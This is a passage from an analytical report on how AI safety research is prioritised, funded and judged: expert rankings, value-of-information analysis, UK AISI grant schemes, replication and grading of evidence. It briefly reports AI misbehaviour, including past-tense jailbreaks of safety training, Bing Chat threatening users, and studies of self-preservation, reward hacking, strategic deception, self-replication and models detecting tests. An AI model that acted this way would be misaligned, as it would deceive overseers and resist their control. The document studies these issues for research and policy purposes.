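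*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a more recent ranking published in July 2026, ranks by importance and value for money separately, which produces two different lists. It covers the security of AI systems and AI's effects on cybersecurity, including policy as well as technical work. Irregular (a security company) and RAND led the project.

They began with five interviews, from which they drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then met at a workshop, proposed more projects and rated each one's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, counting difficulty and coordination as well as money. Researchers also searched public sources for existing work on each of the final 68 projects. The formula for cost-effectiveness was:

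average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Before averaging the importance ratings, they replaced the scores 1 to 5 with −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions the raters had seen. Some of the results appear below.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
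| Protocols for auditing the security of AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| A public hub of security guidance and training materials | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The hub is the least important of the 20 projects for which Gekker and colleagues publish scores, but it is the most cost-effective. Confidential computing is the fourth most important and the least cost-effective. Only the auditing protocols reached the top ten on both measures. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the cost-effective priorities as foundations the field lacks, such as shared resources and incident response plans. The most important priorities tend to need governments, large partnerships or deep technical research.

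A volunteer group with a small grant could reasonably start with the hub, but a government that did the same would neglect work that only it can do, such as setting a national deterrence strategy.

Converting the ratings to a scale that runs up to 100 gives enthusiasts a lot of influence. A project that everyone rates 4 scores 10, while one that half the raters give a 5 and half a 3 scores 50.5, although both average 4 on the original scale. The new scale is sensible if a 5 means ten times as much benefit as a 4, but it makes the order sensitive to single votes. Even if all 14 participants rated a project, one of them moving from 4 to 5 would add 6.4 points. That would have been enough to lift research on writing secure code from fifth place to first. The raters also disagreed more about the deterrence strategy, which came first, than about most of the other 19 projects.

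The cost-effectiveness formula can overrate areas where work is hidden. It divides the credit for a project equally among everyone working on it, so finding one confidential effort in an area that had seemed empty would halve the area's score. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed work inside companies and governments.

Commercial interest is another reason for caution. Irregular sells red-teaming, evaluations and security audits to AI companies and governments. Its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop, and two of the paper's senior figures, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, co-founded the company and own shares in it. Auditing protocols and red-teaming specifications, which scored second and third for cost-effectiveness, could expand the market for what Irregular sells. Another author co-founded a company that makes tools for overseeing AI agents, which are also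 the subject of several recommendations.

The paper discloses all this in detail. RAND had independent reviewers read the disclosure before assessing whether the method or the recommendations favoured the companies. Most rankings do less than this, and people who sell audits may well know which audits are missing. A funder should still want a second opinion on those two projects from someone with no commercial interest in them.

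O'Brien's respondents and Gekker's agree that work on confidential computing is important and hard to do cheaply. Their agreement is useful because the two groups used different methods, though the groups were not entirely separate. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research co-wrote the security agenda, and O'Brien and colleagues thank him for helping with their survey.

### Why a list of risks is not a list of questions

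*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a much larger expert study, ranks the risks themselves. Researchers led the three-round Delphi study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland between September and November 2025. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. Each expert rated up to 24 risks, skipping any they didn't know about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

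They did this for two scenarios. In one, companies and governments carry on as they are, and in the other, they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The five most severe risks in the first scenario were:

- AI systems with dangerous capabilities
- competitive dynamics, or an AI race
- weapons and cyberattacks
- power centralization
- false information

Their average severity ran only from 3.49 to 3.44 on a five-point scale, so the order within the five means very little.

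The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if nothing changes. A catastrophic outcome could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. In a press release distributed by GlobeNewswire (2026), the researchers warn against combining the figures. Because the categories overlap, it would be a mistake to treat them as 18 independent risks of 10% and calculate an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that specialists in a danger often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

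A research agenda that funds work on the worst risk in such a list first may not prevent the most harm, because the value of research depends on how much it would reduce a risk as well as on how bad the risk is. Suppose one risk has an expected harm of 100 and research would reduce it by 1%, while a lesser risk has an expected harm of 20 and research would reduce it by 20%. Research on the first risk would prevent 1 unit of harm, and research on the second would prevent 4.

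Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts which mitigations would work or how tractable each risk is. The two scenarios give a hint about tractability. The experts' estimated chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics was 7% with pragmatic efforts, about 10 percentage points lower than in the other scenario. But the experts could imagine any efforts they liked, and the estimates for riskier areas had more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues say their design cannot separate these explanations for the drop.

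Even a severe and tractable risk may not need research. If the remedy is known and companies won't pay for it, a law or a subsidy would help more than another study. A single technical question can also be relevant to several risks, so adding up its benefits would require looking across the whole list of risks. For example, a reliable way to detect undeclared training runs could help with an arms race, dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study of how effective and tractable different mitigations are, which would bring the exercise closer to a ranking of research.

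### What an answer is worth to a decision

Health researchers have a method, value-of-information analysis, that starts from a decision and estimates how much better it would turn out if the decision-maker knew more. Minelli and Baio (2015) complained in the editorial *Value of Information* that funders mostly set research priorities by consensus among experts and other stakeholders, which tends to lack transparency and may give special interests too much influence.

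Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to require every AI company to adopt a safety technique. The mandate would cost $40 million. It would save $100 million if the technique works and nothing if it doesn't. The regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that it works.

Issuing the mandate now would save 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average and cost 40, for an average loss of 10, so the regulator would do better not to issue it and get 0. If the regulator could first find out whether the technique worked, it would issue the mandate only if it did, gaining 100 − 40 = 60 with a probability of 0.3. The average gain would be 0.3 × 60 = 18, so knowing the answer before deciding is worth up to 18 to the regulator.

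The technical name for this figure is the expected value of perfect information. It sets an upper limit on what the research should cost, as *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a guide to gathering evidence for medical tests, explains. It depends on how likely the current decision is to be wrong and how much a wrong decision would cost. If *p* is the chance that the technique works, *B* the saving and *C* the cost, the value is

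*p*(*B* − *C*) when the regulator would otherwise do nothing, and (1 − *p*)*C* when it would otherwise issue the mandate.

| Chance that the technique works | Best decision without research | Most that research could add |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No mandate | 6 |
| 0.3 | No mandate | 18 |
| 0.4 | Either | 24 |
| 0.6 | Mandate | 16 |
| 0.9 | Mandate | 4 |

Research is worth most when the options are closest in expected value, so this method can reverse a ranking by importance. Suppose another mandate costs 100 and saves 1,000 if its technique works, which has a 0.95 chance of happening. The stakes are much higher, but the regulator should go ahead without waiting for research. Research could only spare it the 5% chance of wasting 100, which is worth 5. Raters asked about importance would probably put this question above the first one, even though answering it is worth less than a third as much.

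If the regulator would decide the same way whatever the answer, the research would not help with that decision. This could happen if a minister has already promised the mandate or if the regulator lacks the legal power to issue it.

Real studies can also be wrong. If a study of the first technique gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the technique works, its value falls from 18 to 8.8. If it is right only 60% of the time, its value is zero, because the mandate would lose money on average even after a favourable result.

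The same calculation can account for urgency. If a perfect study took so long that a fifth of the possible savings were lost, learning that the technique works would be worth only 80 − 40 = 40, and the study's value would fall from 18 to 12.

A real case is the evaluation of U@Uni, an online programme to improve the health of new university students in Britain. *The cost-effectiveness of a theory-based online health behaviour intervention* estimates the value of perfect information at £39 a person for the decision to develop and run the programme, or £18.3 million for one year's new students. For the narrower decision to roll it out, the value is only £1.71 a person. In the analysis, the two unknowns that mattered most were the programme's effect on physical activity and the chance that non-smokers would take up smoking without it. A funder could use this result to decide what to measure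 first.

### What the surveys do not supply

To do the same for AI policy, an analyst needs a specific decision, the decision-maker's options, and the cost and benefit of each option if the technique works and if it fails. The analyst also needs to know how likely the technique is to work, how accurate the proposed study would be, when the result would arrive, and how the decision-maker would respond.

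The expert surveys contain few estimates of cost or of the probability of success. A tractability rating of 4.22 from O'Brien's respondents measures agreement and cannot be converted into a probability that a technique will work. Gekker and colleagues' effort scores are closer to costs but are not in money. Saeri and colleagues collected probabilities of harm, not of a remedy succeeding.

Some of the missing numbers will be guesses. In the first example, the research is worth 3 if a working technique would save 50 and 28 if it would save 300, and estimates of the harm from advanced AI often differ by much more than a factor of six. A single figure would look more precise than it is. Running the calculation over a range of guesses is still useful, because it can show that a question is worth funding under nearly all of them, or under hardly any. It also shows which guess the answer depends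 on, so people can argue about that guess directly.

A survey could collect some of these numbers. It could ask experts for the chance that, by mid-2028, a text watermark will survive paraphrasing at a cost companies can bear, with and without $10 million in funding. This is more specific than asking whether the money would bring "significant" progress on watermarking. Officials could separately say what they would do with each answer. In 2028 someone could check the forecasts for whichever level of funding occurred, and give more weight next time to the experts who had forecast well.

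## Turning a list into funded research

Someone has to pay for the work on even a well-chosen question. A funder typically takes a list, its own or somebody else's, and publishes a call for proposals based on it. It then chooses among the applicants, gives the winning teams money and sometimes computing power or access to models, and collects the results. The question tends to change along the way, because teams write proposals around what they already know how to do, and the budget rules out some of the experiments that the people who wrote the list had in mind.

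A funder that adopts somebody else's list should check whether the people who wrote it have a commercial interest in its recommendations, as some members of the Gekker et al. team do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote its own list and then funded work on it, so it is fairly easy to trace how the list led to projects.

### AISI's agenda and early grants

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our Research Agenda* on 6 May 2025. The agenda covers six kinds of risk: hacking, dangerous science, other crime, AI systems that act without human oversight, disruption to society, and manipulation of people. AISI favours risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially those that the most advanced AI makes worse. It also favours solutions that suit a government-backed organisation. AISI hopes to "motivate support and funding across this research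 field", so the list is partly an attempt to influence what other funders support.

Most entries are broad. One of the more specific plans is to compare how well people with little skill complete hacking tasks with an AI model and with only the internet, much as Hong and colleagues did for laboratory biology. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute says in a post about the agenda that it narrows a question by sketching a safety case for a promising approach and looking for steps in the argument that nobody can yet support. It then tries to restate each gap as a well-defined problem in an existing field, such as theoretical computer science, so that researchers there can work on it.

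AISI began offering grants before it published its agenda. Its first scheme gave 20 teams up to £200,000 each to study how to protect systems such as financial markets and healthcare, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. A second scheme, the Challenge Fund, opened on 5 March 2025, two months before the agenda appeared. The official call, *AISI Challenge Fund*, offers money to "address gaps and challenges identified in AISI's priority research areas". Research Connect's listing for grant-seekers, also titled *AISI Challenge Fund*, gives these areas as safeguards, control (limiting what a misbehaving system can do), alignment and societal resilience.

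The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Grants* sets out the steps for getting a grant of £50,000 to £200,000. An applicant sends a short expression of interest and hears back within two to four weeks. Shortlisted applicants spend about two weeks improving the full proposal with an AISI "research sponsor", and AISI decides within another four weeks. The process should therefore take eight to ten weeks.

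AISI pays funded teams monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones. A team that spends £200,000 evenly over a year must cover nearly £17,000 before the first payment arrives. A university can easily do that, but a small non-profit may struggle, and AISI considers paying in advance only in exceptional circumstances.

### The Alignment Project

The largest scheme run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) funds alignment research, and other governments, charities and companies contribute to it. The dates below come mainly from AISI's *How to apply* and *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

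| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2025 | The call opens with more than £15 million |
| 10 September 2025 | Applications close, with more than 800 from 466 institutions in 42 countries |
| 17 September 2025 | Planned date for first-stage results (AISI shortlisted 101 proposals) |
| 20 February 2026 | AISI announces 60 grants, and the fund reaches £27 million |
| By August 2026 | AISI no longer expects to run the second round it had promised for the summer |
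| September 2026 | A paper appears that credits the fund |

The list behind the call, the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, starts from two challenges: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and designing systems that do not try. AISI divides these into questions for particular disciplines, so an economist can easily find the economics questions. It warns that some areas have more detail only because AISI and its collaborators had worked on them more. It also accepts proposals on unlisted problems and suggests looking at lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a safety non-profit.

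About one in eight applicants reached the shortlist, and 60 of the 101 shortlisted teams won grants. AISI judged the first-stage applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. Outside experts and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The timetable allowed a week between the deadline and the first-stage results. That is probably long enough to reject poor applications but short for judging an unfamiliar idea from another field.

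If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, they received an average of £450,000 each. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients could also get advice from an AISI researcher and access to computing. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported at the launch that up to £5 million in cloud computing credits would be available. This was a lot of money for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area (and Transformer's main funder), had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

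The projects vary a good deal. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are using economic theory to study how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences, and what it should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make the result of training easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses in ordinary language and another checks them. These are long-term projects with uncertain results, and none would help a regulator who has to make a decision within months.

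The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, among the expert advisers who guide the fund's direction and research focus. This doesn't mean that he influenced the award, and such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field. But AISI didn't explain in its announcement how it handled this one, and a public fund ought to publish that.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, the September 2026 paper, concerns alignment work done between pre-training and post-training. It came out seven months after the awards and also lists a grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). One paper is little evidence about the other projects, and most of the theoretical ones will need longer.

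In February, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said that applications for a second round would open in the summer. By August, its notice *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, without giving a reason, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and several members of the alignment team were leaving to found a non-profit called Resolution, but there is no public evidence that this influenced the decision. The 41 shortlisted teams that were unsuccessful in the first round had improved their proposals with AISI's help but had no second round to enter.

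### A philanthropic call

The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call from 2026, asks what countries other than the United States and China can do to make AI safer. The foundation, working with Macroscopic Ventures, expects to give out about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. It groups the projects it wants under five headings:

- recognising what is at stake
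- building leverage
- using that leverage to make AI safer
- helping the great powers to coordinate
- growing the field

Much of this is political, but some of it depends on the technical problems discussed earlier. For example, the foundation suggests that middle powers could act as neutral parties who verify an agreement. They can do this only if somebody develops verification methods that both sides trust.

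Astralis says the first application should take under an hour for someone who already has an idea. This saves a lot of work in a field where most applicants are turned down. If 800 teams each spent a 40-hour week applying, they would use about 18 working years in total. Applications closed on 23 October 2026, and the foundation aims to decide within eight weeks, so the last applicants could wait until 18 December.

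### Whether the lists change what people study

Researchers also use lists without a funder's involvement, for instance to choose a doctoral topic, as Anderljung and Carlier intended. In 2025 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main academic meetings, hosted a workshop on technical AI governance, so at least the label that Reuel and colleagues chose has caught on. O'Brien and colleagues presented their ranking at the same conference and said they aimed to inform investment.

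Citations are easy to count, but the count doesn't show why authors cited a catalogue. An author may have taken the research question from it, or may have cited it in the introduction only to show that a project already under way was important.

The Challenge Fund's call names AISI's priority areas, so their influence on the funding is documented. A resemblance between a list and a later grant is much weaker evidence of influence. For example, tests of hacking ability were among the top areas in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues and are also prominent in AISI's agenda. But O'Brien and colleagues were still collecting answers when the Challenge Fund opened, and AISI had already built more than 80 automated hacking tests by May 2025. It is more likely that the experts on both sides had the same worries than that the survey influenced AISI.

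Reuel and colleagues recommended in 2024 that governments fund research through open calls, and AISI opened two in 2025. These calls are at most a partial success for their catalogue, because the larger one funds alignment research, which the catalogue deliberately leaves out.

AISI could measure its influence fairly cheaply by following the 41 teams it shortlisted but turned down. If most did the proposed work anyway, the grants probably paid for much research that would have happened without them. If most worked on other subjects instead, the money changed what people studied. The rejected proposals were presumably weaker on average, so the fairest comparison would be between teams just above and just below the funding cutoff.

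### What researchers publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what the field produces in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used a keyword search and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and a model to sort these into eight categories by title and abstract. If half of a paper's authors worked at an institution, they credited it with half a paper.

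The companies' safety papers increasingly dealt with alignment and testing, mostly before release. Strauss and colleagues also searched the generative AI papers for words linked to risky uses and effects.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive behaviour | 16 | 6 |
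| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Together these made up about 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies'. None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots, although families had already sued one company over this. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, which companies use every day.

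The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, including those unrelated to safety. Keywords also show only what a paper mentions. A study of whether a model can summarise hospital notes would count under medicine even if no hospital had ever used the model, and only 26% of the medical papers counted as safety research. But the medical search terms were words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so the search could have missed a study that mentioned only doctors and patients. The true share of research on effects after release could therefore be higher or lower.

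The data have other weaknesses. Strauss and colleagues are inconsistent about which model they used as the classifier, and some of their totals disagree. Their citation count omits an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, while the OpenAI papers they did count had 17,709 in total. Including it would have strengthened their conclusion that a few companies dominate. The sample also leaves out Chinese developers, universities outside the United States, and companies' unpublished research. Strauss and colleagues blame the gap on commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, but a count of papers cannot show why people wrote them.

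An earlier study by Delaney and colleagues at IAPS mapped safety research at AI companies. According to Strauss and colleagues, it covered only technical work on safety before release, so it could not have revealed a shortage of research on what happens after release. Strauss and colleagues say their results broadly confirm its findings about where companies concentrate their research. This agreement is weaker evidence than a fully independent study would provide, because they reused its data on papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

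Even with these limits, there is probably a shortage of research on deployed systems, and AISI's spending has done little to correct it. The most relevant scheme, on protecting markets and healthcare, gave out at most £4 million. The £27 million went to alignment, which the companies already study more than most safety subjects.

### Publishable questions and crowded topics

A team that needs publications will favour questions that produce a paper before the grant ends. It would sooner build a new benchmark than spend three years watching how nurses use a chatbot. A funder can check for this bias by asking, a year after each project finishes, whether anyone outside academia has used the result. AISI asks Challenge Fund applicants for "clear pathways to impact" and pays them as they reach milestones, which should help if the milestones aren't papers.

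Funders can also crowd into the same few topics. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, an unofficial page whose figures need checking, estimates that 68% of the funder's roughly $50 million of AI safety spending in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarking. One way to express such concentration is the effective number of topics,

1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²),

where each *s* is one topic's share of the money. If the other 32% had gone equally to four topics, the effective number would be about 2, although the budget would list five. The same page reports that Coefficient Giving launched a $40 million technical call in 2025 covering 21 research areas. A long list helps only if the money ends up spread across it.

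Crowding matters most when nobody knows which approach will work. If ten teams pursue ten unrelated ideas, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If all ten pursue the same idea, it may be little more than 10%. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving partly blames "a dose of groupthink" for the narrow range of AI companies' safety work. The best defence of the Alignment Project's spending is that a mathematician or an economist may try something the companies would not.

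But a fund that recruits from many disciplines can still rely on a few people to define the problem. Buck Shlegeris helped with both expert rankings discussed earlier and also advises the Alignment Project. He runs Redwood Research, whose list the fund recommends to applicants.

Coefficient Giving has since awarded one organisation, Resolution, a grant nearly five times the size of the Alignment Project. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation. Resolution plans to pursue many approaches at once, under research directors with substantial autonomy, and argues that putting the directors in one place will help them fill the gaps in each other's work. They will all report to Irving, though, and Resolution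 concedes that it may take experienced researchers away from other new groups.

### Relying on companies for money and access

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back it. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI says its money does not influence which projects win, and AISI runs the selection. Having AISI choose is a sensible safeguard, but applicants may still avoid subjects they expect a donor to dislike. One way to check for this would be to count the funded projects that tested a donor's products and published findings unwelcome to that donor.

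Access to advanced models is harder to replace than money. Irving thinks work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning or complete access to the internals of the best models is easiest to do inside a company. When he left Google DeepMind, he believed most of the safety research he cared about was of this kind, a view he now calls "a bad take". The Alignment Project's computing credits allow experiments that most academics could not otherwise afford. However, Resolution expects that companies may refuse to share their most advanced models with groups that have not invested heavily in security, which would favour large organisations like itself.

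Credits do not help researchers study how a chatbot affects its users, because the companies hold the records of real conversations. Outsiders rely on news reports and old or heavily summarised chat data, and a field full of studies based on these sources is a sign that researchers lack access to the records. Strauss and colleagues propose that verified academics get limited samples of company records, accredited auditors get more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators can demand whatever they need. They also want legal protection for companies that share records, since these could reveal bias or privacy leaks and lead to lawsuits. Neither AISI's grants nor the Astralis call provides this kind of access or legal protection.

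### Who maintains the tools

Somebody has to correct errors in a benchmark or incident database and pay for its servers long after its creators have published their paper. Project grants rarely cover this, and the neglect may go unnoticed for some time. The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified remained in use until OpenAI audited them in 2026, when companies had already been quoting the scores for more than a year.

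Resolution's grant includes a small budget for grants to others, partly to support shared infrastructure that Resolution itself depends on. Tools that only regulators or smaller groups need may still lack funding. The catalogues also need upkeep. AISI calls its agenda a "snapshot in time", and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Frontier AI Governance* describes *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* as an experiment with a "living" resource.

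Maintaining a tool is not very expensive compared with building it. If a benchmark costs £200,000 to build and a tenth of that each year to maintain, five years of upkeep adds £100,000. A funder could require every proposal for a shared tool to include this cost and name the person or organisation that will maintain it after the grant ends.

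## Deciding when an answer is good enough to act on

A research grant often ends with a paper that reports success, but an official who wants to rely on the method has to know whether it works outside the conditions of the study, and often it doesn't. For example, the audit in protected hardware ran on a model with 8 billion parameters, and nobody has yet shown it working on one fifty times larger. SWE-bench Verified was a useful measure of programming ability for only a year or two. Most image watermarks fail when someone tries to remove them.

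Small changes can defeat a method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites researchers who got past models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. In another study it cites, researchers retrained language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. These models still scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, so a regulator who accepted the benchmarks as proof of reliability would have missed the problem.

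For this reason, few of the questions in the catalogues will be settled permanently, as a mathematical problem is once someone proves the theorem. The catalogue of open problems in frontier AI risk management includes among its "problems" challenges that people will have to keep managing. An entry marked "answered" should therefore give the size of model and kind of attacker the answer applies to, and the date as of which it holds.

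### Five checks

The failures described so far suggest five checks that a method should pass before a catalogue marks its question as answered.

| Check | What would satisfy it | A case that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Replicated | An unconnected team reaches the same finding with its own code and data | Unlearning methods, which lasted much longer in their designers' tests than in other people's |
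| Tested at current scale | The method works on a model close to the frontier | The audit in protected hardware |
| Tested against opponents | Skilled people have tried to defeat it and reported what that cost them | Image watermarks |
| Affordable | Whoever has to pay can run it as often as the rule requires | Showing a failure rate below one in a million, which takes about three million trials |
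| Usable | The responsible body has the access, staff and time it needs | The Hugging Face investigation, in which three people had six days on site |

The evidence for filtering dangerous biology out of training data is mixed. Filtering is affordable, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls careful curation of training data the safeguard currently hardest to remove from a published model. But the results have been only partly replicated, nobody knows how well filtering works for the largest models, and an attacker may be able to give a model the missing documents. A regulator would also have trouble confirming that a company had filtered anything, because companies usually disclose little about their training data. The question could fairly be labelled "partly answered", with these reasons listed beside the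 label.

Not every use needs all five checks. A method for tracking a trend, for example, need not withstand a determined cheat.

### When nobody can repeat the result

Researchers skip replication more often than any other check. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025), a paper for the ICML workshop on technical AI governance, argues that this weakens policymakers. In the paper's terms, a result is replicable if another team gets it again with the original experimental setup, and reproducible if another team reaches the same finding with a different method or different data. Policymakers mostly need reproducible results, because the conditions a regulator faces are never those of the original experiment.

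They argue that papers on computing are multiplying while standards for checking them stay weak. The yearly number of computing papers rose by 72% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 26% in biomedicine. As a result, they say, officials can't tell sound findings from flukes, and companies, which know more, can use the confusion to shape the rules.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams take their main example from economics. In 2010 the paper "Growth in a Time of Debt" reported that growth falls by about two percentage points a year once a country's external debt reaches 60% of national income, and roughly halves at higher levels. Governments cited it in support of spending cuts. Researchers trying to repeat the analysis found missing data, calculation errors and no common trend among developed countries. The paper's effect on policy is less certain. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams connect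 it with a European treaty limiting public debt to 60% of national income, but that figure was already in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. The paper may have given politicians a scientific reason for something they already wanted to do, which is also a danger in AI policy.

A second study is worth paying for because it can make a favourable result much more reliable. Suppose one in five proposed safeguards works, and a study gives a favourable result for 80% of the working ones and 5% of the useless ones. Out of 100 safeguards, 16 working ones and 4 useless ones will get a favourable result, so a favourable result is right 80% of the time. If an independent study of the same quality is also favourable, that rises to about 98%. If the first study was small and detected only 30% of working safeguards, a favourable result from that study alone is right only 60% of the time.

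Unpublished failures make this worse. If twenty teams test the same useless safeguard, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a favourable result, and that team is the most likely to publish. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams recommend three remedies used in other sciences: registering the prediction before running the experiment, using larger samples, and publishing negative results. Larger samples should be easier to get in AI than in medicine, since many AI experiments need no volunteers.

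Their evidence that AI research has a serious problem is rather thin. They count how many papers at a leading conference mention GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which they admit is an imperfect measure. A mention does not show that the code runs. Most of their case rests on analogy with fields such as cancer biology, where a large project managed to repeat only 50 of 193 planned experiments and found effects 85% smaller on average than the originals. The analogy is plausible, but a funder could test it directly by paying teams to repeat a random sample of the safety results that regulators cite.

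Some results are too expensive for any outsider to repeat. According to the safety report by Bengio and colleagues, the cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if that trend continued. Outsiders can instead try to repeat a finding on an open-weight model. The Singapore Consensus puts these models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, so such a study would also come close to meeting the check on scale.

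### Grading weak evidence for officials

Officials often have to work with evidence that fails several checks, so they need to know how weak it is. Uuk and colleagues tried to show this for the evidence on loss of control in an October 2026 assessment. They split the risk into eight properties, such as self-preservation and reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the designer did not intend), and marked each study as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient on three kinds of validity.

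A study's finding is "speculative" if the study has even one "insufficient" mark, however good the rest of it is. If most of the marks are cautionary, the property is "weakly plausible" when the study found signs of it and "weakly implausible" when the study found evidence against it. If most are reasonable, the property is "highly plausible" or "highly implausible" instead. The property's overall grade then depends on its best studies and on whether they agree.

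Six of the eight properties were graded weakly plausible. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. Autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep the copies running, was graded speculative because the only two studies had conflicting results.

The most instructive grade is for situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, including whether someone is testing it. Uuk and colleagues graded it "weakly implausible" because the best-designed study found evidence against it. Stricter scoring makes the grade "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could make it "weakly plausible". The safety report, however, says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Both findings can be right, because Uuk and colleagues assessed systems available up to mid-2025, about one generation behind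 the frontier, and many of their studies could not separate self-knowledge from memorised facts. But an official who saw only the label might conclude that models' behaviour in tests can be trusted.

A grade should come with the age of the models studied and the reason for the grade. "Speculative" can mean that the studies were poor and a better design is needed, or that decent studies disagreed and another study is needed to settle the question.

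Uuk and colleagues also ask regulators not to demand the same standard of evidence for every risk, because a risk with complicated causes looks less well established than one with simple causes, even if it is just as serious. This is reasonable, but if regulators adjust the standard after seeing the evidence, they can justify any fear or dismiss any inconvenient finding. They should say beforehand what evidence they would accept for each kind of risk.

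### How much proof to demand first

The evidence dilemma is hard to escape. Bengio and colleagues trace it to gaps in scientific understanding and to companies knowing things that governments don't. Even when evidence arrives, competition gives companies reasons to ignore it. Major laws also take years to pass, while the best systems improve from month to month, so a government that waits will eventually have to regulate a technology that has changed in the meantime.

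*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) warns that detailed mandates for a new technology risk freezing early assumptions into law and limiting experiments. It cites the Collingridge dilemma: while a technology is new, governments can still change its course but can't foresee its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, changing course is expensive. The EU's compute threshold is a modest example of an early assumption frozen into law, since it has stayed the same while ordinary models have grown towards it.

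*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting is more dangerous, because the available evidence is biased and a high standard of proof therefore favours inaction. Companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and there are no data on an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986, and nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%. The paper also points out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research in order to delay regulation.

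Casper and colleagues' remedy depends on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules, such as a ban on releasing certain models, limit what developers may do with their systems. Process rules, such as a requirement to register a model or report on its risks, govern how developers work. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures and compare their adoption in seven jurisdictions as of February 2025. The EU had fully adopted nine. Britain and Canada had each fully adopted one, a national AI safety institute. No jurisdiction let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its peers.

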